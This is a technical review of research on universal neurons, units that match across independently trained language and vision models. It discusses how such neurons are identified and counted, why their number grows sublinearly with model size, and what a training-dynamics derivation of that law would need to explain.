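# Can gradient-based training explain universal neurons and how their number scales?

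## What the question asks, and the background it needs

Universal neurons are units in a neural network whose activity closely tracks that of units in other, independently trained networks. For example, the language model Pythia-6.9B has a neuron that fires on JavaScript code, and the separately trained OPT-6.7B has one that fires in a closely matching pattern. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reports this pair and counts universal neurons in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. Larger models have more of them, but the count grows more slowly than model size, following a power law with an exponent between roughly 0.5 and 0.7.

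They also offer a reason, arguing that the count would follow a curve of this kind if a network divided its limited number of neurons among the patterns in its data in the best possible way. The argument does not involve training. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge this and write that a derivation from "gradient-based training dynamics remains an important next step". Nobody has yet supplied this derivation, which they say may inform new training objectives or regularisers (terms that steer training towards certain kinds of solution), and these could then shape how a network organises its internal representations.

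### Neurons, features and superposition

The networks in question are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) and carries a vector for each token, the hidden state, through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token separately. For a token with hidden state $h$, the MLP first computes

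$$m = \phi(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}),$$

where training sets the matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and the vector of biases $b_{\text{in}}$, and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry by itself. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A second matrix then maps $m$ back to the size of the hidden state.

A neuron is one entry of $m$. Its value is $\phi(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ is the matching row of $W_{\text{in}}$, so it measures how far the hidden state points in the direction of $w$. Dravid and colleagues compared language models with about 40 thousand to 2 million neurons.

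A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is JavaScript" or "this edge is curved". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) consider defining a feature as a property that reliably gets its own neuron in every sufficiently large model. They find this definition useful for curve detectors, which do recur in this way, but unhelpful for the many features that researchers only hypothesise. It would also make the present question circular, because it defines features as universal. Whether a neuron is monosemantic (responds to one coherent feature) or polysemantic (responds to several unrelated ones) depends on how finely features are divided. A neuron that fires for cats and dogs is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal", and polysemantic if the features are species. Dravid and colleagues give this example, and for this reason they trust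 their measurements of monosemanticity only as relative trends.

Features probably outnumber neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that large language models store information about many people of modest prominence, presumably more people than the models have neurons. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons, which is called superposition. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, written here in the notation of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a vector of features $x$ passes through a narrow middle layer, $h = Wx$, and the model reconstructs $x$ as $y = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$.

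Take three features and a middle layer with two coordinates, which stand in for neurons. Set $b$ to zero and give the features three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

If only the first feature is active, the middle layer holds $(1, 0)$. Projecting this back onto the three directions gives $1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$, and ReLU removes the two negative numbers, so the model recovers the feature perfectly. If the first two features are active together, the middle layer holds $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the model recovers each of them at half strength. This error, called interference, has little effect on average when features are sparse. If each feature is active independently on one input in a hundred, another feature is active alongside it only about 2% of the time.

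The first coordinate goes up for feature 1 and down for features 2 and 3, and the second goes up for feature 2 and down for feature 3, so neither represents a single feature. Rotating all three directions by the same angle preserves the angles between them, so the model performs exactly as well as before, but each coordinate now holds a different mixture of features. Two networks could therefore solve this task equally well, with the same features, and have no coordinate in common. An MLP layer allows fewer such changes because $\phi$ acts on each entry separately. Reordering its neurons doesn't change what the layer computes, but a rotation generally does. Any explanation of universal neurons has to use this difference.

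### Training, and what a power law claims

Training begins with random numbers. A typical recipe draws each parameter from a normal distribution with mean zero and then repeats the gradient descent step

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (a measure of error on the data) and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the parameters a little way downhill. As the learning rate goes to zero the steps merge into a smooth path, the gradient flow, which obeys $d\theta/dt = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. Theorists mostly work with gradient flow because differential equations are easier to solve than long chains of discrete steps. Practical training departs from it: it uses finite steps, estimates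 the gradient from small random batches of data, and usually rescales the gradient as well.

A network's random starting weights still affect it after training. For example, language models develop "massive activations", which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of their activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) kept architecture and data fixed and changed only the random seed. Massive activations appeared every time, but in different coordinates. In a model with 51 million parameters, the dominant coordinate was number 207 under one seed and number 263 under another, and three seeds of Pythia-410m had none of their top three coordinates in common. Similarly, a neuron's index in one network doesn't identify its counterpart in another, so researchers have to match universal neurons by what they respond to.

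A power law relates two quantities by a fixed exponent. For universal neurons it reads

$$\text{count} = c \times (\text{number of neurons})^{\alpha}.$$

On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line of slope $\alpha$. The growth is sublinear when $\alpha$ is below one. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many universal ones, and their share of the total falls to about 40% of what it was. The constant $c$ depends heavily on which models one compares and how, so a theory should aim to predict the exponent $\alpha$.

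### Three kinds of explanation

We can explain such a law at three levels, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. The lowest level is description, in which researchers measure the counts, fit a line and find that it holds across model families. This is useful by itself. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) recalls that Kepler's laws and Boyle's law began in the same way. The better-known scaling laws for the loss of neural networks have not got much further, since no theory yet predicts their exponents robustly across realistic settings.

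An optimality argument goes further and shows that the law would hold if the network were the best possible one by some criterion. Dravid and colleagues propose a model of this kind. It maximises the total value of cleanly represented features under a budget proportional to the number of neurons, and they say it "abstracts away architectural and optimization details".

A dynamical derivation starts instead from the update rule, the initialisation and the data, and proves or calculates where training ends up. It can make assumptions about the weights along the way, but Simon and colleagues ask that a mature theory eventually explain those assumptions from first principles too.

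*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of the dynamical kind. Its data fall into $K$ overlapping clusters, each with its own mean and its own direction along which the answer varies. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons is trained on these data by gradient flow from very small random weights. Because the output is close to zero at first, the neurons hardly affect one another, and each turns towards a direction that correlates with the target. Each stable direction belongs to a single cluster. From almost every random start, each neuron therefore lines up with one cluster, and all clusters are equally likely. This means $K \log(K/\eta)$ neurons are enough to cover all the clusters with a chance of failure of at most $\eta$. For 100 clusters and a 1% chance of failure, that is about 920 neurons.

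Specialisation follows from the equations, without any assumption that it is good for the network. But the theorem covers only the early part of training, in the limit of small initial weights. It describes the direction of a neuron's weights and does not establish whether the neuron stays silent on other clusters. All the clusters are equally important, so there is no long tail of minor features that might produce a power law. In the theorem every neuron specialises, but in one of the paper's experiments, with 25 clusters and ordinary finite training, only about 16% of the active ReLU neurons did.

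### Why optimality does not settle what training finds

It is tempting to think that the second kind of explanation nearly gives the third: training minimises the loss, so it should find the best arrangement. A case with two parameters shows what goes wrong. Let the loss be

$$\mathcal{L}(w_1, w_2) = (w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2.$$

Every point with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ is a perfect minimum, including $(2, 0)$, where the first parameter supplies the whole sum, and $(1, 1)$, where each parameter supplies half. Gradient descent always changes both parameters by the same amount, so the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its initial value. From $(0, 0)$ it can reach only the minimum at $(1, 1)$. To reach $(2, 0)$ it would have to start where the difference is already 2, such as at $(1, -1)$. The same holds for linear regression in general when there are more parameters than data points. Gradient descent moves only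 in directions that the data span, so it ends at the minimum closest to its start, as *Direction Matters* (2020) explains.

The update rule matters as much as the starting point. Coordinate descent adjusts one parameter at a time, so if it starts at $(0, 0)$ and adjusts $w_1$ first, it goes straight to $(2, 0)$ and stops. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) makes the general point that two algorithms can reach different solutions to the same underdetermined problem. In this example, the solutions differ in whether one coordinate or several implement the function, which is also what we want to know about neurons. Neither an argument from the loss alone nor a proof that training converges can settle this. Convergence proofs typically show that the loss goes to its minimum but, as *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) observes, do not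 address which minimum-loss solution training reaches.

Something very similar happens in small neural networks. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 sparse features from a compressed, 64-dimensional input. Networks trained at different learning rates reached practically the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and five more had two. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. When the biases started at negative values and a temporary decay brought them back into range, training reached the monosemantic solutions at every learning rate. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites a related 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that the initial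 weights can produce polysemantic neurons even in a network with enough neurons for every feature.

These toy results do not refute the allocation model, because the networks had twice as many neurons as features, whereas the model assumes more features than neurons. The loss was also not always tied, since the more monosemantic networks had lower loss when Jermyn and colleagues trained them to output the absolute values of the features. But the experiments do show that a count of monosemantic neurons can depend on the learning rate and the starting biases, which the allocation model does not include. The law might therefore hold in trained networks for the reason that Dravid and colleagues give, or for some other reason that produces a similar exponent.

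### The four parts of the task

A derivation has to answer four questions, and an answer to one may leave the others untouched.

**Why do different networks learn some of the same features?** The networks being compared start from independent random weights and often differ in architecture and training data too. Something in the data and the update rule must produce these shared features despite the differences.

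**Why do single neurons match across networks?** Rotating the three directions in the toy model showed that two networks can have the same features and no matching coordinate. A proof must therefore show that training aligns the features with the coordinate axes, as well as that it finds the right features or subspace.

**When do these neurons appear?** A statement about the optimum doesn't describe how a network changes during training, which usually stops before the network has fully converged. When Jermyn and colleagues gave their features unequal frequencies, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss had levelled off, because rare features take a long time to learn and barely affect the loss. The count in a trained model may therefore depend on training time as well as network size.

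**Why does their number grow more slowly than the network?** An answer has to give the number of universal neurons as a function of network size, with an exponent below one that follows from measurable properties of the data and the training. It also has to explain a change in the networks themselves, not an effect of how universality is measured. In an earlier study of GPT-2 models, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found a smaller share of universal neurons in the medium model than in the small one, but their score subtracts a baseline from each neuron's correlation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the share could fall just because the baseline grows with the model. Dravid and colleagues subtract no such baseline, and their count shows no systematic growth in untrained networks, so it is the better target for a derivation.

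## How universal neurons are identified and counted

The number of universal neurons in a network depends on what counts as a match. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, call a neuron universal if it correlates much better with single neurons in other models than with random mixtures of those models' neurons. Dravid and colleagues count pairs of neurons that are each other's best match, without stating a minimum correlation. These definitions can select different neurons from the same data, so anyone who derives a count has to say which definition they are using.

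"Shared" has another meaning in work on multilingual models. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) calls a neuron shared if it is active across several languages inside one model, and reports that the proportion of such neurons has risen as language models have developed. This doesn't conflict with the falling share of universal neurons in larger models, because a neuron that is active across several languages in one model need not have a counterpart in another.

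### Early comparisons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starting weights. They then measured the Pearson correlation between units in the same layer of different networks. If two neurons have activations $u_t$ and $v_t$ at $T$ matching positions in the data, their correlation is

$$\rho(u,v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{u_t-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{v_t-\mu_v}{\sigma_v},$$

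where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. It equals 1 when the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation, and it ignores differences in scale. Correlation can miss nonlinear relations, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, a measure that detects any kind of dependence. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

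Many units had no good counterpart. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of the units in one network had no correlation above 0.5 with any unit in another. This share rose to 92% in the fourth layer and fell to 75% in the fifth. When Li and colleagues required every unit to have its own partner, some pairs matched much worse. They suggest that one network might use six filters for human faces where another uses five, which would leave the sixth paired with an almost unrelated filter.

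Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, matched groups of neurons as well as single neurons. Two groups from different networks match if weighted sums of the neurons in each group can reproduce every neuron in the other, with a relative error of at most $\epsilon$. For two single neurons, the cosine between their lists of activations must be at least $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$, or 0.87 when $\epsilon$ is 0.5. They found very little similarity in most convolutional layers and almost no matches between single neurons or small groups. They left open whether the networks really differ this much or whether the measure is unsuitable.

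Dravid and co-authors reported a more positive result in an earlier paper, from 2023. They found neurons with similar activation patterns across a varied set of vision models and called them Rosetta Neurons. The 2026 paper uses this name for the mutual best matches it counts.

### Correlation above a random baseline

Gurnee and colleagues studied five copies of GPT-2 medium that share their architecture and training data and differ only in random seed. They chose these favourable conditions to get a rough bound on how much universality to expect when models differ more. Their procedure has four steps:

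1. Run all five models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Storing every activation would take too much space, so keep running totals from which the correlations can be computed at the end.
2. Take a neuron in model *a* and compute its correlation with every neuron in every layer of model *b*. Keep the highest value, and do the same for models *c*, *d* and *e*.
3. Replace each layer of neurons in the other models with an equal number of random weighted sums of those neurons, which approximately rotates the layer. Find the highest correlation again.
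4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2 for each model, and average the four differences.

In symbols, the excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m\in\{b,c,d,e\}} \left(\max_{j}\rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_{j}\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right),$$

where $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$ and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with the $j$-th random mixture. A neuron is universal if its excess exceeds 0.5. Subtracting the baseline can change the order of neurons. For example, a neuron with a correlation of 0.75 and a baseline of 0.3 fails the test, while one with a correlation of 0.65 and a baseline of 0.1 passes.

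By this definition, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model are universal, which is a little over 1%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small, so Gurnee and colleagues summarise the result as 1–5%. They acknowledge that there is no principled reason to set the cut-off at 0.5, and a different cut-off would give a different percentage. The choice of comparison model matters less. For universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, the highest correlation with any neuron in the comparison model was on average only 0.105 higher for the best-matching model than for the worst-matching one.

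People can usually tell what the neurons that pass the test respond to. The most common type responds to a particular word or part of a word. Others respond to a single letter, to a comma in the previous position, or to medical text. Universal neurons are also inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that represents one rare feature.

### Mutual best matches

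Dravid and colleagues compare models of roughly equal size from different families, such as Pythia and OPT. These models may split the same text into different tokens, so their activations can't be compared token by token. Dravid and colleagues therefore keep only the boundaries that both tokenisers place at the same byte of the text, and average each neuron's activations over the tokens in each resulting span. This gives both models one value per neuron for each span. Suppose one model splits "JavaScript code" into "Java", "Script" and " code", and the other splits it into "JavaScript", " co" and "de". Apart from the two ends, the only boundary they share comes after "JavaScript", which leaves two spans, "JavaScript" and " code". The procedure averages the first model's activations over "Java" and "Script" for the first span, and the second model's over " co" and "de" for the second.

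For vision models, they line up the grids of image patches instead, resampling one grid if the sizes differ. They match a model that generates images with one that analyses them, using 50,000 generated images. To check whether generated images distort the result, they also match two image-analysis models on both generated and real images. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated ones give about 93% as many matches as the real ones, and the two sets of matched neurons overlap by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

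Once the activations line up, Dravid and colleagues correlate every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, over about 10 million tokens for language models. They keep a pair $(u, v)$ if $v$ has the highest correlation with $u$ of any neuron in $v$'s model, and vice versa. Each neuron can therefore belong to at most one pair. For three model families, they take the neurons of one model that have a partner in both of the others. This requirement is stricter, but it doesn't compare those other two models with each other.

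### Controls on the mutual matches

Every neuron has a best match, even if only by chance, and a larger model offers more candidates, which could increase the number of chance matches. Dravid and colleagues found only a marginal number of matches in the untrained networks over three random seeds. They also tested trained networks after shuffling the positions in one model's activations before computing the correlations. This shuffling pairs a neuron's response to one piece of text with another neuron's response to unrelated text, while preserving each neuron's overall distribution of activations. Roughly 20 to 100 matches remained, with no systematic growth as the models got larger.

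This number is much smaller than independent correlations would produce. In a table with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, a mutual best match is an entry that is the largest of the $2N-1$ entries in its row and column. If all the entries were independent random numbers, each would be a mutual best match with probability $1/(2N-1)$, and the table would contain about $N/2$ matches. That is 20,000 matches for two models with 40,000 neurons each. The chance correlations in the shuffled data must therefore be far from independent, probably because a few neurons have unusually large chance correlations with almost every neuron in the other model. Thousands of neurons then share the same best match, but only one of them can form a mutual match with it. Simulated networks used to test a derivation should reproduce this structure, since independent noise would create far too many matches.

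Dravid and colleagues also tried a looser top-$k$ rule, under which a pair counts if each neuron is among the other's $k$ best matches. They tested several values of $k$ on one series of language models and one of vision models. Higher values gave more pairs, but the scaling exponent stayed within a narrow range below one.

The amount of data matters too, because correlations from a small sample are noisy. In Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, the set of matched neurons became steadily more stable as the sample grew from a thousand to 100 million tokens. The study used 10 million as a compromise between stability and compute, but tested this at only one model size. If larger models need more tokens for the same stability, a fixed sample of 10 million could bias the exponent.

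### An example where the definitions disagree

Suppose that two models have three neurons each, with these correlations:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **a2** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| **a3** | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

If the random baseline is 0.2 for every neuron, Gurnee and colleagues' definition requires a correlation above 0.7. Neurons a1 and a2 both pass because of their correlations with b1, and a3 fails because its highest correlation is 0.35.

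Mutual matching gives a different result. It pairs a1 with b1 because their correlation of 0.90 is the highest in both its row and its column. Neuron a2 also correlates most strongly with b1, but b1 correlates more strongly with a1, so a2 gets no partner. Neurons a3 and b3 are each other's best match, so they count as a pair despite their low correlation.

Two neurons in model A are universal under each definition, but only a1 is universal under both. The excess-correlation count also depends on which model the comparison starts from. Starting from model B, only b1 passes, so the count falls from two to one. The number of mutual matches is the same in both directions.

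### Duplicates, mixtures and weak matches

Neuron a2 in the example could be a near-duplicate of a1. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many near-duplicates they found among the universal neurons, such as several neurons for the same word. Few had the same weights. Two of the explanations they consider are consistent with this. The neurons may respond to the same common feature but to different rarer ones, or they may compute the same feature with independent errors that average out.

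A derivation has to account for duplicate neurons explicitly, because the count depends on the method. If two networks each have ten near-copies of a neuron that differ slightly and at random, there are 100 possible pairs. A pair is a mutual match if its correlation is the highest of the 19 in its row and column of the correlation table. The chance of this is 1 in 19, so mutual matching finds about five pairs. Excess correlation can count all ten neurons, and a theory that counts features would count one. In the theorem by Abedsoltan and colleagues, covering 100 clusters takes about 920 neurons. Two networks of this kind would have 100 learned directions in common, but up to 920 universal neurons by excess correlation and roughly half as many by mutual matching.

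Both definitions can also miss a feature that one network represents in a single neuron and another spreads over several. Suppose that one network has four neurons for four unrelated features, and that each neuron in the other computes an equal mixture of all four, with different plus and minus signs:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 \pm x_2 \pm x_3 \pm x_4).$$

With suitable signs, adding and subtracting the four mixtures recovers each feature exactly. But no neuron in one network has a correlation above 0.5 with any neuron in the other. None can pass the excess-correlation test unless the baseline is negative, and mutual matching would pair them based on small chance differences in the data. The group matching of Wang and colleagues would correctly match the four neurons in one network, as a group, to the four in the other.

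Something like this happens in real networks. Li and colleagues predicted each unit of one network from the units of another, with a penalty for using many units. They needed an average of 4.7 units for each unit in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Predictions in later layers were poor even without the penalty, so the method doesn't show whether features there are spread across more units or differ between the networks.

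Weak matches such as a3 and b3 affect only the mutual definition. The shuffled control shows that few pairs arise from chance alone, but it does not rule out weak matches, because shuffling destroys weak similarities along with strong ones. For example, two neurons that each mix many features might share one feature and become each other's best match at a correlation of 0.2. Changing $k$ doesn't rule out such matches either, since every pair that counts at $k=1$ still counts at higher values. A more direct test would add a minimum correlation to the mutual rule and check whether the exponent changes as the minimum rises.

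## What happens to universal neurons as models grow and as training proceeds

A derivation must reproduce two sets of measurements. Dravid and colleagues compared fully trained models of different sizes and found that the larger ones had more universal neurons, which were also more selective and responded more often to specialised text. Other researchers compared checkpoints, copies of a network saved at intervals during training. Their evidence is much more limited, because their earliest count of universal neurons comes from a quarter of the way through training, when most of those neurons already existed.

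### Growth with model size

For each pair of models, Dravid and colleagues plot the number of mutual best matches against the average number of neurons in the two models. They do this for pairs of increasing size and fit a straight line to the logarithms. The language models have roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and the vision models have 80 million to 5 billion, or 40 thousand to 600 thousand neurons. The exponents are about 0.5 to 0.7 for both kinds of model, and R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is around 0.99.

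The language models grow from 40 thousand to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of matches grows by a factor of $50^{0.6} \approx 10$, so their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of its starting value. With an exponent of 0.5, the number grows sevenfold and the share falls to 14% of that value, while with 0.7 the number grows fifteenfold and the share falls to 31%.

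These exponents are for scaling with the number of neurons. Over the same range, the number of parameters grows about 300-fold, so a tenfold rise in matches corresponds to an exponent of only about 0.4 in parameters. Anyone who derives a law in terms of parameters has to convert it before comparing it with these exponents.

The vision models had very different training objectives, such as matching images to captions, filling in hidden patches and generating images, so predicting the next word can't be essential to the explanation. The objective may still matter, since DINOv3, a family of vision models trained with extra constraints on its intermediate representations, shows no clear scaling law.

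Depth is a further complication, because most theory concerns networks with a single hidden layer, while the measured count is a total over all layers. Dravid and colleagues found matched neurons at many depths, but their distribution across layers did not follow a consistent pattern across model sizes. In Pythia-6.9B, they were more concentrated in the early layers. A one-layer theory would need some account of how each layer contributes to the total.

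The individual curves are short. These are the ones for language models:

| Families compared | Points | Smallest models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, OPT | 6 | 160M, 125M | 12B, 13B |
| OPT, Qwen2.5 | 5 | 1.3B, 1.5B | 30B, 32B |
| Pythia, GPT-2 | 3 | 160M, 124M | 1.4B, 1.5B |
| Pythia, OPT, Qwen2.5 | 4 | 1.4B, 1.3B, 1.5B | 12B, 13B, 14B |
| Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 | 3 | 160M, 125M, 124M | 1.4B, 1.3B, 1.5B |

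No single curve covers the whole range, and the curves aren't independent, because the same models appear in several of them and the three-family counts are subsets of the two-family counts. The vision curves have only three or five points. In the five-point curves, the three smallest image generators come from one family, the fourth from a second and the largest from a third, so some of the rise at the largest sizes could come from the change of family.

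With so few points, small errors matter. If three points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, the slope of the fitted line depends only on the first and the last. If they span a tenfold range of sizes and some peculiarity of the largest models raises their count by 20%, the exponent rises by $\log_{10} 1.2 \approx 0.08$, about 40% of the gap between 0.5 and 0.7. A theory that predicts 0.55 and one that predicts 0.63 are both consistent with these data.

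Some curves that aren't power laws could also fit the data. For example, a count proportional to $(\ln N)^{7.5}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons, would have a slope on logarithmic axes that falls from 0.71 at 40 thousand neurons to 0.52 at 2 million, but a straight line would still fit it with an R² of about 0.998. A derivation that gives a gently bending curve with slopes in this range would therefore be acceptable too.

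### Growing selectivity

Dravid and colleagues also found that the matched neurons, or Rosetta Neurons, become more selective in larger models while the rest do not. They call this the Neuron Polarization Effect. A complete theory would have to predict this separation as well as the number of universal neurons.

In language models they measure selectivity by what a neuron writes. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the hidden state, and each token in the vocabulary has a vector that determines how strongly a given hidden state favours it as the next token. They compute the cosine between the neuron's vector and every token's vector, and then the excess kurtosis of these cosines:

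$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(s-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3,$$

where $s$ is the cosine for a token, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary. It is zero if the cosines follow a normal distribution and large if a few tokens stand far out from the rest. Take a neuron whose cosines are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, except that one token in a thousand has a cosine of 0.5. Its excess kurtosis is about 8.

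The average for Rosetta Neurons rises with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5. For other neurons it stays near zero, falling slightly in Pythia. This measure covers only a neuron's output. A neuron could respond to a single feature even if its output direction favours no particular tokens, for instance because later layers use that output.

Vision models have no vocabulary, so Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to classify each neuron. They gave it the 20 images that activated the neuron most, with maps of where the neuron responded, and it labeled the neuron monosemantic if one visual feature explained all the images. They tested five sets of 100 Rosetta Neurons and five sets of other neurons at each model size. As model size increased, the share labeled monosemantic rose for Rosetta Neurons and fell for the others in OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image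 generators.

The judge is informative but noisy. In a separate test, it predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron, when five of them did. It was right for 79% of the images, compared with 50% for guessing. It also labeled more neurons monosemantic when it was given fewer images, though the gap between the two groups stayed about the same.

Some of the rise in selectivity among Rosetta Neurons could come from how they are selected, because they make up a smaller share of the neurons in larger models. Suppose neurons' selectivity scores follow the same exponential distribution with mean 1 in every model, and matching picks the neurons with the highest scores. If it picks the top 10% in a small model and the top 2% in a large one, the average score of the matched neurons rises from 3.3 to 4.9, even though neurons overall are no more selective in the large model than in the small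 one.

But in this example the average for unmatched neurons also rises, from 0.74 to 0.92, because they now include more of the high-scoring neurons. Dravid and colleagues instead observed a decline among unmatched neurons in Pythia and the vision models. That decline is therefore better evidence of a real change than the more striking rise among Rosetta Neurons. Comparing the same top percentage of neurons at every model size would show how much of the rise is due to selection.

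### Code, mathematics and a JavaScript neuron

Universal neurons in larger models also respond to different kinds of text. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages of the Pile that most activated each Rosetta Neuron and sorted the passages into five categories by source. They scored each category by dividing its share of these passages by its share of the tokens in the text. Mathematics makes up 3.2% of the tokens, so if 6.4% of the top passages were mathematical, its score would be 2.

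In both Pythia and Qwen2.5, the scores for code and mathematics rose with model size, while those for general prose and conversation declined. Random samples of other neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of text and the same number of tokens, so training on more code does not explain the shift in the larger ones.

Dravid and colleagues attribute the shift to rarity, arguing that larger models have room for less important features and that patterns found only in specialised text are rarer. The category sizes don't clearly support this. Code makes up 12% of the tokens and conversation only 4%, yet the shift was towards code and away from conversation. Their explanation may still be right, because a common category can contain many rare features, but testing it would require the frequency of individual features. The mathematics and code categories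 also each come from a single source (GitHub, for code) and have a very distinctive format, which may make them easy for single neurons to detect.

The JavaScript neuron in Pythia-6.9B shows how precise a universal neuron can be. Dravid and colleagues used it to search CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens, the total amount of JavaScript in the collection. They did the same with another neuron from that layer, a non-Rosetta neuron whose top passages were also JavaScript, and trained GPT-2 further on each selection.

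| Selection | F1 score | Perplexity on JavaScript after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta Neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript, by label | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The F1 score combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that were selected. The two shares are nearly equal here because as many functions were selected as there are JavaScript functions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Selecting with the Rosetta Neuron worked almost as well as selecting with the true labels, while the other neuron often selected PHP and other web code.

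This compares only one pair of neurons, so it shows that a universal neuron can isolate a narrow feature almost perfectly, but not how many do. A derivation would have to explain how training produces, in at least some cases, a neuron that barely activates on closely related inputs, which takes more than proving that the neuron's weights turn towards the right direction.

### Counts during training

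Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed universal neurons through training. They used five GPT-2 Small models with different random seeds, at 100, 200 and 300 thousand steps, which are 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training. They applied the excess-correlation test to activations on 5 million tokens, comparing one model with each of the other four separately. These are the average percentages of neurons that passed, at three cut-offs:

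| Training steps | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Nandan and colleagues found that the level of universal neurons at the first checkpoint was already 83% of the level at the last, using the usual cut-off of 0.5. At the other two cut-offs, it was 85% and 83%. They conclude that universal neurons appear early and then increase steadily. But untrained networks have almost no matches by the mutual rule, so the count presumably rose from near zero to most of its later value within the first quarter of training, before their first measurement. A revised version of the paper has the same three checkpoints.

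The observed growth was slowing. Doubling training from 100,000 to 200,000 steps raised the share by 17%, and continuing to 300,000 raised it by under 3%. As powers of training time, these increases correspond to exponents of about 0.23 and 0.07. If the two counting rules can be compared at all, size therefore matters much more than extra training at this stage. Three checkpoints are too few to tell whether the count was approaching a ceiling or a falling learning rate was slowing training overall.

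Existing checkpoints allow measurements earlier in training. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) mentions ten GPT-2 runs from 2021 with 600 checkpoints each, and the five models above appear to be among them. It also releases its own set of runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints, eleven of them from the first 512 steps. Counting mutual matches between these seeds would show when universal neurons appear and whether the scaling exponent changes during training, though only for small models.

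Nandan and colleagues also found that over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. The rate was above 90% in the two deepest layers and lowest around layers 2 to 5.

Even a high persistence rate implies considerable turnover. If 85% of the universal neurons at 100 thousand steps were still universal at 200 thousand, they would make up 4.03% of all neurons. The total at 200 thousand steps was 5.56%, so more than a quarter of the universal neurons would be new. A model of training should therefore allow for losses as well as gains, though some of these changes must be small movements across the cut-off. Nandan and colleagues measured only which neurons passed the cut-off at both times, so a neuron that switched from one shared feature to another would still count as persistent.

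### Does removing the other neurons change anything?

To test whether universal neurons matter to the model, Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of chosen neurons to zero. They measured how much the model's predictions changed using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, and removing those in the first layer had by far the largest effect.

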